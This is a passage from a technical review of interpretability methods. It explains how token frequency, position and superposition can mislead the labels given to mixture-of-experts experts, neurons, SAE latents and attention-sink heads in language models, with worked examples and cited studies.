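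| OLMoE expert | Input score, k = 10 | Input score, k = 5,000 | Output score, k = 10 | Output score, k = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, closes LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, fragments of non-Western names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The games expert receives mostly connecting words such as "and", "of" and "into", so a list of its most common tokens would suggest that it specialises in function words. But its output promotes words such as "raid", "spell" and "dungeon". The expert for name fragments has one of the highest input scores in the model, but promotes a fairly diverse set of fragments.

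Herbst and colleagues also argue that if experts covered broad domains, scores would be high at k = 10. Late-layer output scores are much higher at k = 5,000, which they say suggests narrow tasks. Some of that gap is expected mathematically, because merging categories can never raise a Jensen–Shannon divergence. Finer clusters will therefore tend to give higher scores even for broad specialists, though this is only a tendency because the clusters at different k aren't exactly nested. Subtracting the random expert's score removes sampling noise but not this effect, so the low scores at k = 10 are better evidence against broad specialisation than the rise at k = 5,000.

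### When the router may be responding to frequency itself

A large and statistically secure lift can still have the wrong explanation. Suppose that very common tokens, including the comma, make up 30% of the invented text, and that the expert receives 25% of all of them. That is 75,000 tokens, and the other 50,000 in its input come from the remaining 700,000. The comma has a lift of 2, and so does the whole group of common tokens. Comparing the comma only with tokens of similar frequency gives

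within-band lift = P(active | comma) / P(active | common token) = 25% / 25% = 1

The expert tends to receive common tokens, and the comma is one of them, so calling it the comma expert would be wrong even as a description of its input.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, tested whether word frequency could explain an apparent specialisation in grammar. Their small model has 8 layers of 1,024 experts, each with a single neuron. Its early layers separated function words from content words, but function words are also the most common words, so the router might have been sorting by frequency. To check, they took the 50 most frequent content words, such as "time" and "city". In the space the router uses, these words should lie near the function words if the router sorts by frequency, and near other content words if it sorts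 by grammar.

In all eight layers, grouping by grammar fitted the positions better than grouping by frequency, and the advantage tended to grow with depth. Ternovtsii and Bilak also compared 15 pairs of one function word and one content word whose frequencies differed by less than a factor of two. The router separated these by grammatical class in every layer. The evidence is reasonably good, though it comes from 50 words and 15 pairs, and 200 random shuffles can't by themselves justify the reported p-values below 0.001. Grammar also fitted better from the first layer, which doesn't fit well with their summary that early layers sort by frequency and later ones by grammar.

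The number of "grammar experts" in the model depends on the cut-off. Ternovtsii and Bilak use the odds ratio, which compares the odds of reaching an expert for one kind of token with the odds for all other tokens. The ratio is about 2.5 for commas and the invented expert. With a minimum of 1.5, 30–40% of the experts in each layer count as enriched for grammar, but only 77 of the first layer's 1,024 experts count as specialists with a minimum of 10. Both figures include a correction for the false discovery rate.

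Other researchers propose frequency itself as the label. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) compares the OLMoE experts whose largest neurons have the highest and lowest weight norms. The low-norm experts respond most to less frequent tokens such as "ach", "erry" and "Ireland", and the paper concludes that high-norm experts specialise in frequent ones. Most entries in a model's vocabulary are rare, though, so a list of strongly activating tokens may contain mainly rare ones for almost any expert. The evidence therefore comes from the difference between the two groups, with three experts in each.

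### Frequency also distorts the damage

It might seem that ablation would settle the matter, but the size of the damage depends on frequency too. Suppose that removing a component lowers the logit of the correct next token by δ and changes no other logit. If the model gave that token a probability of p beforehand, the loss rises by

ΔL = δ + ln(1 − p + p e^(−δ)) ≈ δ(1 − p) for small δ

With δ = 0.5, the loss rises by 0.06 if p was 0.9, and by 0.50 if p was 0.01. The component did the same thing in both cases, but the measured damage differs by a factor of eight. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) notes that models predict rare tokens less accurately, so p will usually be lower for them. A component that helps every token equally can therefore look like a specialist in rare ones.

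Dividing the increase in loss by the starting loss overcorrects. The starting loss was 0.105 in the first case and 4.6 in the second, so the relative increases are 60% and 11%, which makes the component look like a specialist in easy tokens. It is safer to compare tokens with similar starting losses, or to remove a matched control and measure its effect on the same tokens. The relevant frequency is that of the next token, so for a comma expert, the starting loss depends on how predictable the word after the comma is, not on how common commas are.

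Stolfo and colleagues removed one of GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons, which lower the model's confidence, and found that the effect on a prediction depended on the model's loss before the removal. The neuron slightly worsened predictions that were already right, but prevented large losses where the model was confidently wrong. It would score highly in a search for neurons that matter on difficult tokens, whatever those tokens had in common.

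### Neurons that shift predictions by frequency

Token frequency can also be useful to a model. When a model is unsure of the next token, it is reasonable for it to guess according to how common each token is. The output of Pythia 410M, a small open model, moves closer to the overall token frequencies when the model is less certain. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that control this shift, which they call token frequency neurons.

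They first counted tokens in the model's training text and defined a direction in the space of logits, with one entry for each token i:

v_i = log f_i − mean(log f)

where f_i is the token's frequency. Adding a × v to the logits multiplies the odds between any token and one ten times rarer by 10^a. With a = 0.1, the commoner token gains by a factor of 1.26, and with a = −0.1 it loses by the same factor.

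They then adapted their test for entropy neurons to see whether a neuron's effect passes through this direction. The total effect is the mean absolute change in loss when they ablate the neuron. The direct effect is the change that remains when they also restore the logits' original component along v. The share that passes through v is

mediated share = 1 − direct effect / total effect

GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B both contain neurons with a mediated share of about 0.6, meaning that restoring a single direction among tens of thousands removes more than half of the change in loss. Some other neurons had negative shares. Their effect grew when the frequency direction was restored, because the two parts of the effect had partly cancelled each other. GPT-2's training text isn't public, so its token frequencies came from 500 million tokens of a similar collection.

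One neuron in Pythia 410M shows why it helps to measure a neuron's effect on the output. Its output weights point against v, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur. The weights alone would suggest the opposite effect. On ordinary text the neuron also lowers the model's confidence. But on passages repeated word for word, limiting its activation raised the entropy of the predictions, so the neuron had been making the model more confident.

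This use of frequency differs from the confound because the label describes what the neuron writes, and the evidence for it is an intervention rather than a count of the neuron's top tokens. The intervention does not fully separate an effect on token frequency from the promotion of function words. Common tokens are largely function words and punctuation, so a neuron that promotes function words would also write partly along v, and restoring v would remove that part of its effect too. A comparison with a direction for function words would help to tell the two apart.

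### Are rare-token neurons special to rare tokens?

Three papers from 2025 describe a small group of neurons that specialise in predicting rare tokens. In the first, *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) took tokens from the less frequent half of the vocabulary and kept only correctly spelled English words. They ablated the last-layer neurons one at a time and ranked them by the mean absolute change in loss on these tokens. In Pythia 410M, the top 1.7% had more influence than the trend among lower-ranked neurons would predict. They called this pattern a plateau and the highly influential neurons rare token neurons.

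The ablations are good evidence that these neurons affect the prediction of rare tokens. Their name also implies that they affect rare tokens in particular, which a ranking on rare tokens alone can't establish. Suppose removing neuron X changes the loss by 0.04 on rare tokens and 0.05 on common ones, while removing neuron Y changes it by 0.03 on rare tokens and 0.001 on common ones. X ranks higher, although only Y specialises in rare tokens. An entropy neuron could also rank highly just because rare tokens tend to be difficult to predict. The selection is circular to that extent, since any neuron with a large effect on all tokens would get the same name.

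*Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, partly supplies the missing comparison. It excludes the rarest tokens, which behaved erratically, and divides the rest into rare and common at the 15th percentile of frequency. Across several GPT-2 and Pythia models, about 1% of neurons formed a plateau for rare tokens, and no plateau appeared for common ones. Liu's paper found a similar contrast with a different cut-off.

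Higher starting losses can't fully account for this contrast. If they multiplied every neuron's effect by the same amount, the whole curve would move up on the logarithmic plot and keep its shape. A plateau requires some neurons' effects to increase more than others'. Those neurons could be specialised in rare tokens, or certain neurons, such as entropy neurons, could matter more wherever the model is likely to be wrong. Comparing rare and common tokens with the same starting loss would separate the two explanations. In one analysis, Liu matches rare and common tokens on length, part of speech and position in the sentence, but not on starting loss.

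The shapes of the two curves also don't show how any one neuron affects both rare and common tokens. The neurons on the rare-token plateau could be the most influential ones for common tokens too, without departing from the trend in the common-token curve. Reporting each neuron's effect on rare tokens and on common tokens, using tokens that weren't used to select it, would show directly whether this is the case.

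Evidence that doesn't come from the ranking might avoid this circularity, and Liu and colleagues offer some. In all five models of their first paper, the weights of the chosen neurons had a different statistical structure from those of random neurons. The claim that the chosen neurons tend to be active together is less well supported. In GPT-2 Large, the average correlation was 0.004 among neurons that boost rare tokens, 0.011 among those that suppress them, and 0.012 among random ones. The follow-up found more consistent signs of coordination, again compared with random neurons. But most last-layer neurons have very little influence, so a random group differs from the chosen one in influence as well as in any link to rare tokens. A better control would be a group of neurons that have just as much influence on common tokens.

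## How does position get mistaken for token type?

Some tokens tend to occur at particular positions in a text. Full stops and closing quotation marks come at the ends of sentences, capitalised words come mostly at the beginnings, and some models put a special start token before every input, so that token always has position 1. A component that responds to a position will therefore be much more active on some tokens than on others, and its activity can look like a preference for those tokens.

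### "The" and "the"

Suppose a component is active on 90% of the tokens that begin a sentence and on 5% of all other tokens, whatever the tokens are. In the text used to label it, 80% of the occurrences of "The" begin a sentence, and "the" never does. The component's activity on the two tokens is then

P(active | "The") = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73%
P(active | "the") = 5%

It looks like a detector of the capitalised word. If one token in 20 begins a sentence, the component is active on 9.25% of the text, so the lift of "The" is 73 / 9.25 = 7.9. Matching for frequency wouldn't reveal the mistake, because "The" would still have a much higher lift than an equally common token that rarely begins a sentence. Comparing tokens within each position does reveal it:

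| | Begins a sentence | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 90% | 5% |
| "the" | no cases | 5% |
| All other tokens | 90% | 5% |

Token type can be mistaken for position just as easily. Suppose a second component is active only on "The", and that a million tokens of text include 50,000 sentence beginnings. "The" occurs at 5,000 of those beginnings and 1,250 times elsewhere, so the component is active on 10% of sentence beginnings and 0.13% of other tokens. Someone who sorted its activity by position would find it 76 times as likely to be active at the start of a sentence as elsewhere.

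### Early positions differ before training

Because attention in language models is causal, reading only the current and earlier tokens, the first position can attend only to itself. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, show that this makes it unusual before the model has learned anything. In a randomly initialised attention layer, the attention weights are almost equal, so the output at position i is roughly the average of i value vectors, the vectors that attention mixes. If these are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², the variance of the output is

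Var(o_i) ≈ (1/i²) × i × σ² = σ²/i

Position 1 keeps the full variance, position 4 keeps a quarter of it, and position 16 keeps a sixteenth. When Li and colleagues fed random vectors into an untrained layer with 32 positions, the standard deviations followed the predicted curve almost exactly. Even an untrained network can therefore contain components that seem to respond most strongly to the first position, or to whatever token usually occupies it.

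Stacking layers adds another bias, toward the first token. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network made only of causal attention layers, every token's context converges on the first token as depth grows, regardless of content. With equal attention weights, the third position draws 33% of its content from the first token after one layer, 61% after two and 79% after three. The share rises because what the third position takes from the second already contains some of the first token.

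Real transformers don't collapse in this way, because the residual stream keeps much of the current token's content. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues included this effect in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) and found that a finite number of layers spreads influence more broadly across positions, often in a U shape. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, their calculation had an average discrepancy from the measured influence of each position about 85% lower than that of the attention-only calculation.

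### Neurons and latents that track position

In 2023, Voita and colleagues found neurons that respond to position in OPT, the same model family in which they found the token detectors. They had noticed that some neurons were never active beyond the first few positions, so they measured the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the position:

I = (1/T) Σ_pos [ f_pos log(f_pos / f) + (1 − f_pos) log((1 − f_pos) / (1 − f)) ]

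Here f_pos is how often the neuron is active at a given position, f is how often it is active overall, and T is the length of the texts, 2,048 tokens. The result, I, is zero if the neuron is equally active at every position. A neuron counted as positional if I was above 0.05.

This threshold favours neurons that cover many positions. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is active on exactly the first 20 positions scores 0.055 and passes. A neuron that is active only on the first position scores 0.004 and fails, even though its activity also depends only on position.

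These neurons' patterns were the same on Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code, which is evidence that they track position and not tokens. The tokens at position 500, for example, have little in common across the three. (This argument doesn't work for position 1 if every text begins with the same start token.) In the 125-million-parameter model, ten neurons in the second layer were each active over several separate ranges of positions, and together they covered the whole text. Larger models had fewer neurons with such precise patterns. Voita and colleagues also trained a small model without positional encoding, the signal that normally gives a transformer each token's position. That model still developed positional neurons, though not the precise repeating kind.

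The mutual-information test finds only neurons that track position from the start of the input. The sentence-start component in the example above would score close to zero, because sentences begin at different positions in different texts. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) also looked for latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph. They studied SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Such latents are often hard to label from examples. For each latent, they projected the residual stream onto the vector that the latent writes, and calculated the projection's rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the context. They classed a latent as tracking position in the sentence, paragraph or context if the absolute correlation was above 0.4.

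Latents tracking position in the sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, and those tracking position in the context appeared throughout the model. The first two categories overlap because newlines tend to follow full stops. A latent that correlates with the distance from one usually correlates with the distance from the other. Sun and colleagues also added newlines that did not mark a new paragraph. The paragraph latents did not respond to them, which is good evidence that these latents are not newline detectors. A list of top examples could easily have suggested that label, or "capitalised words" for a latent whose activity peaks at the start of a sentence.

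### The attention sink: start token or first position?

Researchers also label attention heads by position, and have since tested some of these labels by pruning the heads. A common label is "first-position head". In most language models, many heads put a large share of their attention on the first token even when it is irrelevant to the text, which researchers call an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports an average share of 56% in the later layers of the smallest GPT-2. If a model's input always begins with a start token, "start-token head" would describe the same attention pattern equally well, and ordinary text could not show which label is right.

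Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, separated position from token type by swapping the start token with the token at position 16. They used 100 passages of 64 tokens and measured the share of heads whose average attention to a position was above 0.3.

| Model | Position | Heads with a sink there, start token at 1 | Heads with a sink there, start token at 16 |
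|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 93.2% | 91.8% |
| | 16 | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 98.8% | 88.6% |
| | 16 | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1 | 98.3% | 16.8% |
| | 16 | 0.0% | 63.8% |

The start token and the first position both draw attention. In the Llama models, the first position keeps most of its attention sinks without the start token, and the start token creates new ones wherever it is placed. In Mistral, the sink mostly moves with the start token. A head can pass the threshold at two positions, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%.

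The figures for position 1 may be somewhat too high, because the average includes the 15 positions that come before the relocated start token and can't attend to it. If those 15 positions gave all their attention to position 1, a head would need only 9% from the later positions to count as a sink. But a measurement without any start token supports the same conclusion. The first position was still a sink in 93% of heads in Llama-2-7B and 92% in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 3% in Mistral.

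Removing the start token can affect some layers more than others, which an average over layers hides. When Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed it from Llama-3.2-1B in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, the overall share of heads with a sink at the first position fell from 90.3% to 79.5%, but from the third layer onwards the share fell only from 91.5% to 90.9%. The early heads depend partly on the start token, while the later ones form sinks almost as often with any first token. In Mistral, removal reduced the overall share from 87.5% to 1.9%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, which stops later positions from attending to the first token once a text is long enough, but they did not test this explanation by training models with and without the sliding window.

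Training seems to matter too. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that models trained with a start token always in first place lost the sink when that token was removed, while models trained without one formed a slightly weaker sink at whatever token came first. The Llama results show that removing a start token does not always eliminate the sink, even in models trained with that token always in first place. In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), a fixed token inserted near the beginning of the text during training drew the sink away from the first position.

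An end-of-text token can act as a sink, a position that attracts a large share of attention, just as a start token can. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) put an end-of-text token at the beginning of a text or 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, leaving the rest unchanged. They divided the attention each position received by the number of positions able to attend to it, because fewer positions can attend to a late token. In a model with ordinary attention, the end-of-text token was the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of cases, wherever it stood. Without it, the first position was the strongest sink in 58% of cases. So a sink forms at the first position by default, but in this model a special token elsewhere usually becomes a stronger one.

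### What makes the first position special?

Where the first position does matter, "position" could mean at least two things: its index, which the model receives through the positional encoding, or its lack of earlier tokens to attend to. Kiya and colleagues tested these separately, using text without a start token. All five of their models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes position by rotating the queries and keys, the vectors that determine attention scores. They began by giving the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. The sink hardly weakened in any model. In Llama-2-7B, the share of heads showing the sink fell from 93.1% to 92.7%.

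Forcing the token at position 16 to attend only to itself, as the first token always does, raised the share of heads with a sink at position 16 from 0.7% to 84.0% in Llama-2-7B, from 0.1% to 74.2% in Llama-3.2-3B, and from zero to about 50% in Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B. In Mistral, the share rose only from 3.7% to 15.1%. So for most of these models, even "first-position head" is not quite accurate, because the heads will attend to a later position if that position's attention output contains only its own value vector.

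Peng and colleagues explain how the model can use this difference. Averaging different value vectors produces a shorter vector because they partly cancel. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output had an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at the 65th. The decline is much gentler than in an untrained layer, partly because the value vectors share a common direction that averaging preserves. The feed-forward networks in the first two layers amplify the difference, producing a very long vector at the first position. This vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the text, and heads in later layers attend to it.

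Li and colleagues tested the link to the untrained bias by training small Llama-style models in which they multiplied the attention output at position i by √(i/T), with T = 2,048. This gives every position the same variance at the start of training. The ordinary model developed a sink, but the modified one had almost none and predicted text about as well. Multiplying by √i also equalises the variance, but it only weakened the sink. The two multipliers differ only in overall scale, so unequal variance can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying by √(i/T) cut the attention output by at least half at every position they tested, up to 512.

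GPT-2 arrives at a sink by another route. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so researchers can change one and leave the other alone. Its queries also contain a learned constant, the query bias b_Q, which contributes

Δ_j = b_Q · (x_j W_K)

to the attention score of position j, where x_j is the residual stream at j and W_K is the matrix that produces keys. This term is the same whichever token is attending. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the first feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into one with extreme values in three of its 768 entries, and that these entries make Δ_1 very large in most heads. They then intervened on each part and measured the attention that position 1 received from the second half of 40-token inputs. (They left out the first half because early tokens have few other positions to attend to.)

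| Intervention in GPT-2 | Share of the sink that remained |
|---|---|
| Set the start token's embedding to zero | 99.7% |
| Give position 1 the vector for position 2 | 3.0% |
| Remove all position vectors | 17.5% |
| Exchange the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 6.2% |
| Make the same exchange with the raw position vectors | 99.0% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 44.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 50.3% |
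| Disable the three extreme entries in the key matrices | 65.2% |
| Disable three random entries | 100.0% |

The first two rows show that this model's sink depends on the position vector and hardly at all on the token. The second row also shows that attending only to itself isn't enough to make a position a sink in GPT-2, because position 1 still attended only to itself after the change. In the RoPE models, the sink depended on self-attention and hardly at all on the index. Heads with the same label and the same attention pattern can therefore depend on different properties of the first position. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that sinks also occur in models without query biases, without feed-forward networks or without positional encodings, so no single part of this mechanism is necessary in general.

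### Designs that separate token from position

Stratifying is the least intrusive method, since it leaves both the text and the model unchanged. Researchers compare different tokens at the same position by calculating

stratified lift = P(active | token, position) / P(active | position)

For the sentence-start component, this value is 1 for "The" both at the beginning of a sentence and elsewhere. But the method needs examples of each combination of token and position. The text has no "the" at the start of a sentence, and a start token that always comes first can't be separated from position 1. Rare combinations may also be unusual in ways other than position. For example, "The" in the middle of a sentence often belongs to a title or a name.

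Researchers can create the missing combinations of token and position by swapping tokens. If they change "The" to "the" at the beginning of sentences, the sentence-start component should still be active on 90% of them, while a detector of the capitalised word should stop responding. However, a lower-case word after a full stop is probably rare in the training data, and the model may process the full stop as part of an abbreviation. The component could then be inactive even if it does detect sentence starts. Moving a start token to position 16 produces even more unusual text, and the swap also puts an ordinary token in first position. Swapping two ordinary tokens between the same positions would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the text.

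Shifting moves a whole passage, for example by putting another paragraph in front of it. This keeps the tokens in order but gives each of them more context to attend to. Deleting the start token shifts every other token one position earlier, but it also raises the loss. Peng and colleagues measured a rise from 2.66 to 2.79 in Llama-3.1-8B. Changing only the position indices leaves the text intact. With RoPE, however, attention scores depend on position only through the difference between two indices, so adding the same number to every index has no effect. Kiya and colleagues instead changed the index of one token, but a random index often places the first token's key after the token attending to it, which never happens in training.

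Shuffling a text's tokens breaks the link between token and position while keeping each token's frequency the same. A component that depends only on the current token will stay active on the same tokens, and one that depends only on the index will stay active at the same positions. But shuffling also destroys grammar and meaning, so any component that relies on context may behave differently. It moves the sentence boundaries too, unless the researcher keeps the full stops in place. Shuffling is more informative when the behaviour survives. Peng and colleagues cite work by Gu and colleagues in which the attention sink persisted on random sequences of tokens, so the sink can't depend on meaningful text.

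Repeating one token throughout the input varies position while holding the token constant, but Kiya and colleagues found that it can also make later positions behave like the first. An attention sink usually comes with extremely large activations at the same position. In Llama-3.2-3B, a repeated token produced these activations at every position, even though attention was spread over many positions. The average of identical value vectors is the same vector, so the attention output at every position was like that of the first, which attends only to itself. When they inserted one different token near the beginning, the large activations persisted up to that token and subsided after it. This happened consistently in three of the five models. Someone using repeated tokens to test a first-position component could therefore find it active everywhere and wrongly conclude that it responds to the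 token.

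## What does superposition hide from a token-type label?

Superposition can cause a token-type label to leave out other things a component responds to, even when the component's preference for the token is real and not just an effect of frequency or position. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this token is a comma" or "this text is in French".) One neuron or expert may therefore help represent several unrelated features.

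### Why features share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then recover the list:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction representing one feature. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the others. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

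The pentagon lets the network represent three more features than it has dimensions, and some arithmetic shows why this works. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.31. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are absent, the network reads 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the remaining two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a bias of −0.31 removes the small positive ones. The bias also lowers the correct reading to 0.69, which longer vectors can partly make up for. Recovery fails when both neighbours of feature 1 are present and feature 1 is absent, because their contributions add up to 0.62 and the bias removes only half of that. But if each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, both neighbours occur together on only one input in 10,000.

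The filtering step is essential to superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares linear and ReLU decoders for a pair of features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers almost all of their variance, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

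Large networks have much more room for features than the pentagon, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of their toy results would generalise to real networks.

Suppose a neuron's activation is the horizontal coordinate in the pentagon. If feature 1 points to the right, the neuron responds to it with strength 1 and to each of the two neighbouring features with strength 0.31. The neuron is polysemantic, but the examples that activate it most strongly would all show feature 1.

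A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as Shi and colleagues point out. For example, two features can lie along the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), where they don't interfere, but the first neuron still responds to both. A label that names only one of the features is incomplete whether or not superposition is the cause.

### What the strongest examples leave out

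Suppose a neuron responds with strength 3 to feature A, which occurs on 0.1% of tokens, and with strength 1 to feature B, which occurs on 2%. The two never occur on the same token. In a million tokens, its activity looks like this:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Activation on each | 3 | 1 |
| Total activation | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of total activation | 13% | 87% |
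| Places among the top 20 examples | 20 | 0 |

Someone who read the top 20 examples would name the neuron after A. They would have to read past the first thousand to find B, which accounts for 87% of the total amount the neuron writes, though not necessarily 87% of its effect on predictions.

Drawing examples at random from the neuron's active tokens reveals B but may miss A. Only one active token in 21 shows A, so 20 random examples include none with probability (20/21)²⁰, or 38%. Dividing the range of activations into bands, here 0 to 2 and 2 to 4, and drawing ten examples from each reveals both features. Counting the tokens in each band then shows how much each feature contributes. Bands that hold equal numbers of tokens work less well. The top tenth of this neuron's active tokens would contain 1,000 examples of A and 1,100 of B, so drawing two examples from each tenth would still miss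 A about a quarter of the time.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest inputs in the image network ResNet-50. They set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on every validation image. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most, 0.2% of the total, accounted for only 1.5% of its effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the half that activated it least accounted for 23%.

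These figures count helpful and harmful changes alike, so small fluctuations on thousands of images add up. An image in the top 100 also matters about eight times as much as an average one. Neurons in language models may be inactive on most tokens, which would make their effect more concentrated. Still, a label based on 100 images leaves out nearly all of what these vision neurons do. One neuron in the last group of layers responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore fit labels to the whole range of activations, writing each label as a weighted sum such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + ….

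### One neuron, three labels

The choice of text can also determine which feature appears in a neuron's top examples. If the text contains no examples of A, the invented neuron will be labelled a B neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported a case of labels that changed with the text. They studied BERT, then a widely used language model. They took the final-layer vector at the special token that BERT puts in front of each sentence, treated each of the vector's 768 entries as a neuron, and looked for the sentences that activated each one most.

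Neuron 221's top sentences from any one of three datasets would have justified a confident label, but the label would have been different for each dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, the neuron responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something.

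Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections, without knowing whether a set was random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the collections. Both annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets of sentences that lay furthest along a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, about the same rate as for neurons. The samples were small, with 25 sets for neurons, 33 for random directions and 29 for random sentences.

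Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, the collections occupy such different regions of BERT's space that a linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its vector. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each collection. Second, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so ten sentences from the same neighbourhood will share a topic even if the direction doesn't represent it. Third, people see patterns that may not be there. One annotator found about 0.56 patterns per set, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

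The illusion persisted without outliers, so they were not its main cause, although the most distant 1% of Quora questions made up 48% of the top activations in that collection. Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For 1.9% of the neuron-token pairs tested, the token became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance.

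This illusion also appeared with random directions, so it doesn't require superposition. To address both problems, a label should be based on several kinds of text and on the whole range of activations.

### Experts that serve unrelated features

An expert is much larger than a neuron, and a layer typically has only 8 to 128 experts. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions, so several must share an expert. Lasy and colleagues call these topics and constructions micro-domains and distinguish two hypotheses about how experts divide them. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, related micro-domains go to the same expert. One expert might handle anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, and "the medical expert" would be a good label for it. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, an expert handles unrelated micro-domains, so no single topic describes it.

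One reason to expect superposed specialisation is that it reduces interference. Anatomy and diseases often occur together, so they would interfere with each other in a shared expert. Herbs and computer code rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with less interference. Training should therefore favour routing unrelated micro-domains to the same expert, just as the toy networks could safely overlap features that rarely occurred together.

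The other reason is load balancing. Designers usually add a training penalty that pushes the router to spread each batch of text evenly over the experts. If a batch contains mostly medical text, the router has to send medical tokens to many experts, which works against having one medical expert. This argument depends on small batches, so it looks weak for OLMoE, which was trained on batches of 4 million tokens. A batch that size would ordinarily include many topics. The batch size for gpt-oss-20b, the other model studied, isn't public.

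To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used SAE latents as stand-ins for micro-domains and asked which latents lead the router to select each expert. For expert i and latent f, they calculated

m_i = h_i − τ_i
c_if = z_f d_f · ∇m_i
S_if = E[c⁺_if | i selected] − E[c⁺_if | i not selected]

The router's score for the expert is h_i, which must exceed τ_i for the expert to be among the k selected. The gradient of the margin m_i, multiplied by the latent's activation z_f and output vector d_f, estimates how far the margin would fall without the latent. The superscript + sets negative values to zero. A high S_if means that the latent specifically supports the selection of this expert.

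They took the 20 highest-scoring latents for each expert, had a language model describe each latent, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with one coherent domain should have all 20 in a single cluster. The average was 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B. Random assignment to 50 clusters of equal size would give

50 × [1 − (49/50)²⁰] ≈ 16.6

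So the latents are somewhat more related than random ones, but far from a single topic.

The random figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size, but real clusters probably differ in size. If five of the 50 clusters held 60% of the latents, random assignment would spread an expert's latents over only about 12 clusters. The observed counts would then be close to random, and experts would have even less thematic unity than the comparison with 16.6 suggests. The prediction of a single cluster is also too strict, since an expert that did specialize in medicine could have latents in separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and drugs.

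A more serious problem is that Lasy and colleagues assigned each latent to at most one expert. They did this to isolate what distinguishes the experts, but it could raise the counts. OLMoE selects eight experts for each token, so eight experts could all specialise in medicine. Suppose they do, and 80 latents carry the medical signal. If experts could share latents, all eight could have the same 20 medical latents, each with a count of 1. With exclusive assignment, each expert gets ten medical latents on average. Its other ten places go to weaker latents, and if those are spread at random over the clusters, the count rises to about 10. A layer of pure domain specialists could therefore produce nearly the count observed in OLMoE.

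This requires medical latents to be scarce, and they may not be. The OLMoE SAE has 32,768 latents for 1,280 places, and the gpt-oss SAE has 131,072 for 640. But only latents that strongly affect the router are useful, and those may be much scarcer. Repeating the count with shared latents would settle the question.

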